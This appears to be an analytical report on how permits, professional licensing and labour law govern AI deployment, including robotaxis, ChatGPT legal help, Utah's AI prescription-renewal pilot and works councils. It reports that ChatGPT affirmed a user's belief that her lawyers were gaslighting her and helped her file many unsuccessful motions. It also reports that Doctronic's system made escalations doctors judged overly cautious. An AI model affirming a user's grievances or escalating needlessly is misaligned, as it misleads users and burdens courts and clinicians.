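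The charter permit also made it possible for Tesla to serve San José's airport, which it has had permission to do since October 2025, according to 洗车日 (2026) in *特斯拉没进加州自动驾驶许可名单，还能跑机场吗？*, an article on the Chinese site Sina Finance. The driverless pilot programme's ban on airport trips never applied to Tesla because its cars had drivers.

The commission lifted that ban in December 2026. Its September draft would have required a company to submit the airport's written permission, the DMV's approval of the area and an updated safety plan, and then wait for written notice from CPUC staff. The Sina article reports that under the final decision a permit holder needs only the airport's consent and an email to the commission. But the article is labelled as AI-generated, so the commission may have dropped the approval step late, or the article may be wrong. Either way, the decision does little for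 Tesla, which would have to join the automated-vehicle programme before it could send a driverless car to an airport.

Tesla has still taken part in the rulemaking. It told the commission that a system's operating limits contain trade secrets and opposed making companies publish them. It also opposed the public posting of airport approvals. The draft rejected both arguments, at least for basic facts such as area, speed and weather. The disclosure requirement would apply to companies in the programme, so it would not cover Tesla's current service.

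### Cruise and the power to suspend

Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, was the first company California allowed to charge for driverless rides. It applied in November 2021 and was approved in June 2022, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*. On August 10, 2023, the commission approved wider permits for both Cruise and Waymo in San Francisco.

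Less than two months later, on October 2, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's early public account described the collision and the stop but left out the dragging. The company met the DMV the next day. The DMV said the video it saw there ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the rest from another government agency, but Cruise said it had shown the whole recording. A law firm Cruise hired to investigate later found that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

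The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on October 24. Its main stated reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise's CPUC permission to carry passengers lapsed automatically, because the commission's rules require a company to keep its DMV permit. Two days later Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country.

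The suspension of its permits hurt Cruise much more than the financial penalties, which were small. Cruise agreed to pay the CPUC $112,500, paid $1.5 million under a settlement with NHTSA, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report to federal investigators. Its chief executive resigned within a month of the suspension, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. GM cited the cost and the competition, so the suspension was not the only cause, but Cruise had not resumed paid driverless service by then. The CPUC still listed Cruise's three permits as suspended in August 2026.

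On the whole, permit powers worked in this case. California took Cruise's cars off the road without first having to win a lawsuit or prove a crime. Suspending a bad taxi driver removes one person, but every Cruise car ran the same software, so a single decision covered the whole fleet. The state was able to use a licence designed to vet carriers to oversee the driving system itself.

Cruise's cars kept running for three weeks after the crash, and the DMV learned the most important fact about it from another agency. The permit gave the state strong power over Cruise once officials knew what had happened, but did much less to ensure that they found out.

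The rules were also unclear about how an operator could resume service after a suspension. One CPUC decision requires the commission to determine, after the DMV restores a permit, that service can safely resume. Another only keeps the commission's permit suspended until the DMV has acted. Under the September 2026 draft, the operator would have to show that it had fixed the problem, and CPUC staff could then reinstate its permit.

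### A narrower order against Waymo

In November 2026 the DMV imposed a more targeted restriction on Waymo. On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11 the DMV amended Waymo's permit to bar it from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

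Like Cruise, Waymo extended its response beyond California. It stopped carrying passengers on freeways everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May over the same kind of error, told federal regulators in June about more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed work zones, and then resumed. California acted after the company's own fix had failed, and wants evidence that the cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the restriction.

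Waymo called the episodes largely isolated and noted that the Highway 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions. But a car that drives into a closed work zone puts road workers at risk, and the state did not have to wait until a car hit one. Because the DMV changed the permit instead of suspending it, Waymo could keep carrying passengers on ordinary streets. A regulator that can act in steps may also act sooner, since it does not have to choose between shutting a company down and leaving it alone.

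### The Minneapolis ordinance

Minnesota has no state law on automated vehicles, so Minneapolis was freer than San Diego to regulate them. Waymo began testing in the area in November 2025 with fewer than ten cars, all with drivers. In September 2026 four members of the city council proposed an ordinance that would require a licensed driver in every driverless car as a "safety monitor". The monitor would have immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator and earn at least the minimum wage (Rogelberg 2026, *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*).

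The council passed the ordinance on October 1. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it, and on October 15 an attempt to override the veto failed 7 to 5 (CBS News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*, 2026). An override needed nine votes. Frey called the measure a back-door ban on companies like Waymo and said he wanted "thoughtful regulation for safety" (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*, 2026). Its supporters promised to try again.

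The ordinance would have been a human-presence rule, which a company can meet only by having a person there. It was also AI-specific, like New York's Take the Wheel Act, although its requirement was the oldest in the taxi trade.

Supporters gave both safety and jobs as reasons, and the safety case is mixed. A July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. The researchers counted only crashes that people would typically report to the police. If that result held in Minneapolis, a city that cared only about crashes would want more of these cars. But none of the four cities has a winter like Minnesota's, and even California's broad approval excludes widespread snow and ice. Unions have objected that the cars cannot cope with severe weather.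 A monitor could also move a car that was blocking a street, as Waymo's cars did in San Francisco's power cut. These are reasons for a person in the car during the first winters, or until a company has shown a good record in snow. They do not obviously justify one on a dry afternoon in July. (Whether a person who rarely has to intervene would react in time is a separate problem.)

The jobs argument is more straightforward than the safety argument, but it depends on how companies respond. Supporters wanted to protect thousands of rideshare jobs. If Waymo had launched with monitors, it would have needed a paid worker in each car and lost much of the saving from automation. Waymo called the proposal a "de facto ban", which suggests that it would have stayed away. The city would then have gained no monitors, and the rule would have protected existing Uber and Lyft drivers. That may still be what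 the council wanted. A cap on taxi numbers has much the same effect, and the council could have defended the rule openly on those terms. Tying it to safety made it easier to attack, because the crash data mostly contradict the safety argument.

### Britain and Japan

Britain has given local licensing authorities a veto over automated taxi services, which California refused to do. Existing British law requires separate licences for the drivers of taxis and private hire cars, a requirement that a driverless car cannot meet. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a permit for automated passenger services, lasting up to five years, that exempts the holder from taxi, private hire and bus law. Ministers grant the permit, but if the service resembles a taxi or private hire car, they must first get the consent of every licensing authority in whose area it would run. In London, that authority is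 Transport for London. Ministers must also consult the emergency services and the authorities responsible for the roads.

Britain, like California, regulates the vehicle separately from the carriage of passengers, and the vehicle goes through a national safety process. In June 2025 the government said it would bring the permit scheme forward to spring 2026 to allow early pilots, and planned to put the rest of the Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

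The consent requirement would have given San Diego what it asked for, but it also creates the patchwork that the CPUC wanted to avoid. Greater Manchester's ten boroughs each license taxis, so a robotaxi company that wanted to cover the whole area would need consent from all ten. The authorities that can refuse consent also license the robotaxi's competitors, who will lobby them.

Since April 2023, Japan's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless Level 4 services if the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the police, grants a permit. The commission must ask for the local mayor's opinion but does not need the mayor's consent. One condition for a permit is that the service should improve the convenience or welfare of local residents, a test that California does not apply when Waymo wants to enter a new city.

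The Japanese law also requires a designated supervisor, who may watch from a distance. The first permit, in May 2023, went to a service in the town of Eiheiji, where one person could monitor three slow shuttles on a former railway line. A company that charges for rides still needs the ordinary licence for a taxi or bus business. When Waymo came to Tokyo in 2025, it worked with the established taxi company Nihon Kotsu, whose drivers drove the cars manually while Waymo gathered data on the city's streets.

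## Professional licensing in law and medicine

US states license doctors and lawyers as individuals, so a company cannot get a medical licence for its software. States also reserve certain acts, such as prescribing drugs and giving legal advice, to licence holders. A company whose software does either directly for the public risks breaking the law, however good the software is. By contrast, Waymo can run taxis without drivers because California issues passenger permits to companies.

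About a quarter of US jobs require a license, according to Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025). Lawyers and doctors hold only a small share of these jobs, but much of their work is reading, reasoning and writing, so language models can now do a good deal of it.

### Why software cannot hold a licence

A state legislature defines what counts as practising a profession, and a licensing board decides who may practise it. Most board members usually come from the profession. For lawyers, the state's highest court normally has the final say. Applicants must have a degree, pass an exam and have a good enough record.

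Nippon Life, an insurer that is suing OpenAI over legal help from ChatGPT, accepts that ChatGPT can pass a bar exam but objects, in a complaint quoted by PYMNTS, that it "has not been admitted to practice law" in Illinois or anywhere else in the country. Licensing requirements other than the exam assume a human applicant. *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, by the law firm Quarles, explains that most state medical and pharmacy laws assume a licensed person issues each prescription. Some states have recently passed laws to restrict licences to humans.

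The assumption that a licence holder is a person has a practical purpose. A board can enforce its standards because a doctor who loses her licence loses her living. A model has no living to lose, but its maker can lose business, as Cruise did when California suspended its permits, so a state could in principle license the maker or the system. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

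For now, lawyers and doctors mostly use AI under their own supervision. A lawyer may let a paralegal draft a contract, and a doctor may let an assistant take a patient's history, as long as the licence holder checks the work and takes responsibility for it. They can use AI models on the same terms. A law firm can use a model to draft a contract for a client, for example, though courts have punished lawyers who filed a model's invented citations without checking them. If the company that makes the model sells the same draft directly to the client, the company may be practising law without a licence.

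### Legal information and legal advice

States prohibit the unauthorised practice of law, which broadly means doing legal work for someone else without a licence. People may represent themselves, and anyone may publish information about the law, but the line between legal information and legal advice is hard to draw. A website that explains how long tenants have to answer an eviction notice gives information, whereas someone who reads a tenant's notice, tells her it is defective and drafts her reply gives advice, because he has applied the law to her facts.

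Publishers of legal forms and self-help books have avoided practicing law without a license by keeping their material general. Software makers have found that harder. In 2011 a federal judge in Missouri allowed a case against LegalZoom to go forward because the company's program filled in legal documents from customers' answers to a questionnaire, which went beyond selling blank forms. LegalZoom then settled the case.

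A chatbot crosses the line into legal advice even more easily. A tenant can start with a general question, then add her dates and paste in the notice, and the answers will become advice though the product has not changed. Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, told Marketplace that writing someone's contract has always counted as practising law, yet ChatGPT will do it on request. A bar association could send a cease-and-desist letter to an unlicensed person who wrote contracts, but with a chatbot, she said, it is hard to tell whether the user or the company is responsible.

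The best-known US action against an AI lawyer did not address this question. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called the world's first robot lawyer. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, accused the company of claiming without evidence that its service could replace a human lawyer. According to the complaint, DoNotPay had not tested whether its output was as good as a lawyer's or hired lawyers to check it. The final order required the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also barred DoNotPay from advertising that a product performs like a human professional unless the company has evidence.

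The order changed DoNotPay's advertising more than its product, since the company could go on drafting letters as long as it described the service honestly. Separately, an Illinois law firm, MillerKing, sued the company for practising law without a licence, but a federal judge dismissed the suit in 2023 because the firm had not shown that it was harmed.

Nippon Life has a better claim to have been harmed. Its opponent, Dela Torre, had settled a disability claim on terms that ruled out further action. Unhappy with the result, she gave ChatGPT her correspondence with her lawyers and asked whether she "was being gaslighted". ChatGPT replied that she was, according to Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire*. She dismissed the lawyers and, with ChatGPT's help, filed a motion to reopen the case, which the court denied in February 2025, according to National Law Review. The complaint alleges that she produced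 21 motions, a subpoena, eight notices and statements, and a new lawsuit with ChatGPT's help, according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*.

Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. It also wants a permanent injunction to stop ChatGPT from giving legal advice to individuals. In May 2026 OpenAI asked the federal court in Chicago to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026).

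Both sides agree that ChatGPT is not a lawyer. That cannot be a complete defence, because only someone without a licence can commit unauthorised practice. OpenAI's other argument is stronger. Dela Torre represented herself, signed her own filings and could have copied them out of a book. But ChatGPT also read her letters and told her that her lawyers had misled her, which a book could not have done. Nippon is also an odd plaintiff, because these rules exist mainly to protect people from bad advice, and Nippon did not receive the advice. The insurer wants compensation for having had to answer the filings. A court could grant that without banning legal advice for every other user, many of whom have no lawyer.

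OpenAI has tried to deal with the problem through its usage policy. The policy, as quoted in AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation*, rules out legal or medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". In effect, this applies the licensing rule to the customer. But a layperson will have difficulty noticing when general information has turned into advice, and the policy does not prevent the model from answering.

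In 2020 the supreme courts of Arizona and Utah loosened the restrictions that keep non-lawyers out of the legal business. Arizona dropped its ban on outside ownership of law firms, so a technology company can now own one if the firm has a licence and a lawyer responsible for compliance. Utah set up a sandbox in which approved companies can offer legal services in ways that would otherwise be unlawful, including through software, while reporting to a court-appointed office. Arizona's reform makes AI legal services easier to fund but still requires licensed people to give the advice, whereas Utah's can allow software to give it.

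### Maps that counted as surveying

Michael Jones, a photographer in Goldsboro, North Carolina, flew a drone over customers' land and used software to stitch the pictures into a single map. He did not think of himself as a surveyor, but in December 2018 the state's surveying board notified him by letter that it was investigating him. The following summer it warned him to stop or face a civil injunction and possibly criminal charges, and he gave up most of the mapping work. The Institute for Justice, the libertarian law firm that represents him, says at least half a dozen drone operators have received similar letters.

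North Carolina's definition of surveying covers much more than marking property boundaries, which is what most people understand by the word. Jones did not want to mark boundaries, but the board says an unlicensed person may not give a customer an aerial photo that contains location data or anything else from which the customer could take measurements. According to the Institute for Justice's *Petition for Rehearing* (2026), adding a scale bar to a photo is enough to require a licence, and Jones would have to work under a licensed surveyor for nine years to get one.

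He sued, arguing that maps are speech and that the First Amendment protects them. In May 2024 a federal appeals court rejected the claim (Fortune (2024)). To decide whether the licensing law was aimed at speech or at professional conduct that happens to involve speech, the judges considered whether the speech had economic, legal, safety or health consequences, whether it took place in public, and whether the state was trying to silence unpopular views. The court treated private maps for paying customers as conduct and applied a relaxed standard, which the law easily met.

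Two years later, the US Supreme Court cast doubt on that reasoning. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on March 31, 2026, it ruled for a counsellor who had challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors (Gibson Dunn, 2026). Her therapy consisted entirely of talk, and the Court held that the state was regulating speech as speech. The Court nevertheless declined to hear Jones's appeal on April 20. His lawyers asked it to reconsider, arguing that the appeals court's test might well have upheld the Colorado law too. That request was still pending in mid-June, according to MGM Law's *Drones, Maps, and the First Amendment* (2026).

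Jones took ordinary photographs, and a program turned them into something a customer could measure. North Carolina defines the work reserved for licensees by its result, so the definition applies however little the operator did, and even though no legislator had such software in mind. A general-purpose model that calculated a field's area from a satellite picture might well fall under the same definition.

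*Chiles* could change this, starting with advice. In 2025 another federal appeals court, in *Upsolve v. James*, treated New York's unauthorised-practice law as a restriction on speech that needs a real justification, though not one that meets the strictest test. If that view spreads, states will find it harder to reserve activities that consist purely of words for licensed professionals. Restrictions on prescribing are much less vulnerable to this kind of challenge, because a prescription authorises a pharmacist to hand over a drug and so is more than an opinion about what a patient should take.

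### The prescription renewal trial in Utah

US pharmacies may dispense prescription drugs only if a practitioner licensed under state law has prescribed them. A chatbot can answer a patient's questions about her blood pressure tablets, but she still needs a clinician to renew the prescription.

A 2024 Utah law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can temporarily waive rules for companies that test AI under its supervision. In October 2025 the office and the state's licensing division signed an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company. The service covered by the agreement opened in January 2026.

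The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the procedure for renewing a prescription. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system checks a national prescription database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and recent lab tests. If everything fits the clinical guidelines, the renewal goes to her pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system. Otherwise, the case goes to a doctor. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and the pharmacist can send a renewal back to a doctor.

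Doctronic may renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances, and patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals. The list of about 190 permitted drugs includes vitamins and hay fever tablets, but also the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide, for which a mistaken renewal could do serious harm.

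Doctors check less of the system's work as the trial goes on:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the event |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10 percent of renewals each month, plus escalated cases every quarter |

The trial would thus move from case oversight towards something closer to system oversight, although Doctronic's own doctors would still do the sampling.

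Utah allowed this without changing the statute. Its licensing division promised not to pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as the company keeps to the agreement. It made a similar promise to any doctor who appears as the "named prescriber" on a renewal but has no contact with the patient. Even in the third phase, then, a prescription can carry a licensed person's name although no licensed person has considered it. Naming a doctor may help with federal law, which Utah cannot waive, but the agreement does not give that as the reason.

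Doctronic must send the state monthly figures on how many prescription renewals it approved and refused and how often doctors agreed with its decisions, along with complaints and any harm it learns of. Ordinary medical licensing doesn't produce comparable data, so a state doesn't know how many of its doctors' renewals a colleague would have questioned.

### What the first results can support

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as lab results, about the rest. They considered 31 percent of the escalations overly cautious.

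When the first doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of the cases where the system recommended one. In about two of every 100 requests, the system would have renewed a prescription against the judgement of both doctors. This count is generous because a case passes even if one doctor objected, but doctors also disagree with one another about renewals by human colleagues.

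The bigger problem is that the doctors judged each renewal on information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, or the patient left out a diagnosis, the reviewer saw a file that looked complete and approved it. High agreement is therefore better evidence that the AI reasons well than that it takes a good history. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, though the state has since begun an independent review.

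A few months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. An outside team had found potential weaknesses by deliberately attacking the system, but the office thought these were unlikely to harm typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits either. The planned number of patients is small for judging rare harms. Even if none of the first 250 patients were seriously harmed, the true rate could still be about one in 80. In August 2026, after seven months, the trial was still in its first phase.

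The evidence Doctronic offered beforehand was weaker still. Its proposal cited a comparison with doctors in 500 urgent-care consultations, in which Doctronic's leading diagnosis matched the doctors' in 81 percent of cases and its treatment plan matched theirs in 99.2 percent. The company's founders co-wrote the study, and treating a new complaint in urgent care is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months.

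### The medical board's objection

On April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the trial. Its members wrote that every refill requires a new clinical decision about doses, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who renew without one may stay on outdated treatment for years. They also complained that they learned of the agreement only after the service was live. In its proposal, which is part of the agreement, Doctronic had promised to share its results with the state medical board.

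The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal, that practising specialists had vetted the plan, and that the board's role was advisory. They also told the 11 signatories they should have acted in a public meeting. The board and the office have since set up a joint working group.

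This is a fairly strong reply to the demand for immediate suspension, because patients in the first phase had the protection the board wanted. It barely addresses the later phases, which were the reason for the trial. The American College of Physicians focused on those phases, urging the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence.

In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered, but did not settle, whether to require access to the patient's existing health record. This would address the main gap in the results, since the system relies heavily on what patients remember and choose to mention. The memorandum rightly compared this access with the information clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. Holding the software to a higher standard than a busy clinic may be sensible for a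 new technology, but it needs a separate argument.

### Wellness products and information products

Besides licensing, a company that offers medical AI has to consider the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Under federal law, software can be a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The maker's claims about the product are a large part of the evidence of intent, so a change of wording can move the same model out of the category. This kind of reclassification is much easier than it was for Tesla, which had to put a person in the driver's seat.

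A 2016 law exempts software from regulation as a medical device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The law also exempts some software that makes recommendations to health professionals, provided that they can examine the basis for a recommendation and reach their own view. This second exemption does not cover recommendations to patients, so a program that suggests a likely diagnosis may need no FDA review if it advises doctors but can count as a device if it advises patients.

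In January 2026 the FDA somewhat relaxed its guidance on both exemptions. Wearables that estimate measures such as blood pressure can now qualify as wellness products if the manufacturer makes only wellness claims. Software for doctors may now offer a single recommendation when only one makes clinical sense, while the earlier guidance favoured a list of options. Neither change exempts a chatbot that diagnoses patients.

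The products follow these lines closely. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health the same month for people who want to discuss their own medical records, and said that it was not meant for diagnosis or treatment. It sells a separate product to hospitals. OpenEvidence, which answers clinical questions, reserves full use for verified health professionals. Doctronic provides information through a free chatbot that helps people understand their symptoms, and charges $39 for care from a licensed doctor in a video visit.

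Labels like these can be accurate and still mislead. A person who describes chest pain to a wellness product wants to know whether to go to hospital, even if a disclaimer tells her to consult a doctor. Legislators have mostly worried about chatbots that claim too much, and a New York bill would stop them from posing as licensed professionals. The device rules, however, give companies a reason to understate what their products do.

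Doctronic does the opposite for prescription renewals, presenting its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, instead of as a device. Some experts told ABC News that the company had crossed into the FDA's jurisdiction, and its executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). If that holds, a state contract largely replaces federal device review.

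### Who licensing protects

Defenders of licensing argue that it is needed to ensure competence, because patients and clients usually cannot judge the quality of a service until the damage may already be done. Critics reply that a licence is a poor measure of how well a particular task is done. Doctronic argues in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, while the Utah board writes as though each renewal involved a careful reassessment. These accounts cannot both describe normal practice, and Utah's trial measures only the AI. The state could test them by having independent reviewers assess a mixture of renewals from the AI and from ordinary clinics without knowing the source of each.

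The case is stronger on responsibility. A licence holder is a known person whom a board can discipline and a patient can sue. Michelle Mello of Stanford, in the commentary *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), notes that Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for the system. The state agreement leaves patients' legal remedies intact, so a court might override the disclaimer, and the company has malpractice insurance. Still, an injured patient would have to contest the disclaimer before trying to establish fault. However, Utah can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, which is far more power than a board has over a careless doctor.

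Mello also points out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups and could lose that opportunity. The limit on renewals without a visit partly addresses this concern. But a patient with no regular doctor may get neither a check-up nor medicine when a prescription expires.

The main argument against licensing is that it restricts supply and raises prices, so some people go without. According to the proposal, all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least part of their area. Allensworth makes the same argument about law, where many people cannot afford a lawyer for even a simple contract. A chatbot may be a poor substitute for a good lawyer, but for these people the alternative is usually no help at all. However, bad legal help also costs the other side money and takes up the court's time, as in the Nippon case. Bloomberg Government's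 *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* warns that AI filings can look expert and contain serious errors. That is a reason to make hopeless filings cheaper to throw out, whether AI or a person wrote them.

Critics add that boards protect their own members. Allensworth watched Tennessee's alarm installers' board pursue a programmer whose facial recognition software helped schools and hospitals keep out unauthorised people, which the board thought was close enough to installing an alarm. The programmer told the board that getting a licence would take months, and by then competitors had caught up. A board of installers had little reason to read its powers narrowly, and North Carolina's surveyors had not much more. It would be unfair to assume the same motive in Utah, where the doctors' worries about drug interactions and side effects are specific and testable, but they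 were also judging a competitor.

R Street would replace licences with voluntary certification by private bodies. It cites research finding that lighter licensing could offset more than 90 percent of the harm that automation does to workers' chances of moving up the income ladder. That research concerned industrial robots and workers' incomes, so it is evidence about how licensing affects workers, not about whether patients would be safe without it. Certification may be enough for alarm systems and aerial photographs, where a bad result mostly wastes money, but it is much less attractive for blood thinners, where a mistake can seriously harm the patient.

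Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes a middle course in which AI systems would have to meet common standards before they practise, as doctors do. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a developer changes a system after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Because a company can replace the model behind a service overnight, an AI licence, unlike a doctor's, would have to name the version it covers and lapse when the company makes a substantial change.

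## Labour law and collective agreements

Labour law determines what an employer owes the people already doing a job, whereas licensing determines who may do it. Labour law can therefore affect the deployment of an AI system that any company may lawfully use. Employers may have to consult staff before introducing a system, honour a union contract that limits automation, pay compensation for an unlawful dismissal or keep a minimum crew.

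### Works councils and staff monitoring

In German workplaces with at least five employees, staff can elect a works council. Under a 1972 law, an employer needs the council's consent before introducing technical devices meant to monitor the behaviour or performance of staff. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides. A council can therefore delay a system and bargain over its terms, but cannot block it indefinitely.

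The courts read the rule very broadly. A device need only be capable of monitoring, whatever the employer intends, according to *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung*, a guide by Gehrmann, Holdampf-Wendel and colleagues (2026) for the digital industry association Bitkom. Much ordinary office software meets that test. CMS's *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI* gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, whose automatic meeting minutes let anyone trace who said what.

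On 16 January 2024, a Hamburg labour court refused a works council's request for an injunction to ban ChatGPT and similar tools at a medical technology manufacturer and remove the company's guidelines on them from its intranet (Fingerle and Schubert, 2024). The company had let employees use ChatGPT voluntarily, through private accounts and at their own expense. The court refused because the employer had no access to the accounts and so could not use them to monitor anyone.

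The reasoning follows from the statute, but it gives employers an odd incentive to have staff use their own private chatbot accounts. This may not require the council's consent, while a company account with logs and controls over confidential data usually will. With private accounts, however, the employer has little idea what staff are pasting into the chatbot.

A Hesse appeal court narrowed the councils' power further in December 2024, when it held that they cannot use the monitoring rule to force employers to accept data protection terms. Councils often want to set rules on how long a company keeps personal data and where it stores them, and they now need the employer's agreement to do so.

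Newer parts of the German law address AI specifically. The employer must tell the council in good time how a planned AI system works and what effects it will have. The council may also bring in an outside expert without proving that it needs one, though it and the employer must still agree on the person and the cost. Councils also have a say over the criteria for hiring, transfers and dismissals, even if AI helped to draw them up. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) notes that this right may apply to a tool that selects people for redundancy but typically not to a general assistant that answers questions and drafts text.

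French employers must consult their staff committee before introducing new technology that affects staff, but they need not follow its opinion. Judges can enforce this right by stopping a project until the employer has finished consulting. In July 2025 a court in Créteil ordered the publisher Infopro Digital to switch off all the generative AI tools it had given its staff, with a penalty of €1,000 for each day it failed to comply. The journalists' union SNJ reports that management had argued that generative AI was not a new technology.

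Later rulings turned on what a tool does to people's work:

- In January 2026 a court in Nanterre required the engineering company CS Group to consult over two programs that track employees' skills. The text of the order, by the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre (2026), records that the company had planned only to inform the committee. The old program already used AI, but the new ones would cover the whole staff and feed into annual reviews, according to CMS's *Déploiement de l’IA*.
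- In February 2026 a Paris court found that a four-month voluntary trial of Copilot needed no consultation. CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important* explains that the employer had not yet decided to adopt the tool and that the committee's fears about lost jobs and more intense work were hypothetical.

French employers cannot always avoid consulting the works council (CSE) by calling a deployment a trial. CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l’IA* describes a February 2025 case in which the Nanterre court suspended tools that the employer said were still in testing. If the label were always enough, an employer could extend a pilot until the council had nothing left to discuss.

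These rules make employers explain their systems, but mostly to the people who work with them. A German employer must hand over existing documents but need not create new ones. Neither country's consultation rules require the results to go to a safety regulator.

### Automation clauses in union contracts

Works councils get their powers from statute, whereas American unions mostly have to bargain for theirs. The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, won limits on AI in 2023 after a 148-day strike. Under the agreement, AI cannot count as a writer, and a studio cannot require a writer to use it. A studio must tell a writer if material it hands over came from AI. A writer may use AI if the studio consents.

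The agreement mainly affects pay and credit. Rewriting someone else's script pays less than writing a new one, so a studio could have generated a rough draft and hired a writer cheaply to fix it. Under the agreement, a machine's draft does not count as a script, which prevents this. Studios could still generate drafts but lost much of the financial reason to do so.

The 2023 contract, which ran until May 2026, did not settle whether studios could train AI on writers' work, and the guild only reserved its right to object. In December 2024 the guild urged the studios to sue AI companies that had used their scripts without permission. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, but over their characters rather than scripts.

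Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts bargained directly over automation. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, broke off talks in June 2024 over a gate in Mobile, Alabama, that processed lorries without a union worker. The union struck for three days that October and won a 62 percent pay rise over six years, but the two sides did not settle automation until January 2025. Their contract bars fully automated terminals and equipment, defined as those that work without any human interaction. Ports may introduce semi-automated equipment only after the two sides agree on staffing and workforce protections.

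The East Coast contract runs until September 2030, so better software alone will not lift the ban before then. Los Angeles and Long Beach already have highly automated terminals because the separate West Coast union accepted automation in its 2008 contract in return for other benefits. The two unions represent much the same trade, which suggests that the East Coast ban reflects bargaining strength and preferences more than the danger of the machines.

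Neither the writers' agreement nor the ports contract is a safety rule. The writers' disclosure clause gives information only to the writer, who needs it to claim the right fee. The ports contract sets how many people must work beside a crane but does not require anyone to publish how often the crane fails.

### Dismissals over AI in China

Chinese law lets an employer end a contract when a "major change in the objective circumstances" has made it impossible to perform and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. The employer then pays severance, normally a month's wages for each year of service. If the dismissal was unlawful, the worker can claim double that amount. In three publicised disputes, employers argued that replacing a job with AI was such a change, and all three eventually lost.

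| | Beijing | Hangzhou | Guangzhou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Collecting map data by hand, since 2009 | Checking the output of AI models, since 2022 | Graphic design, for three years |
| Employer's offer | No proven talks on a new role | Another post at 15,000 yuan a month, down from 25,000 | Severance only |
| Arbitrators | For the worker | For the worker | For the employer |
| Courts | For the worker, twice | For the worker, twice | For the worker, twice |
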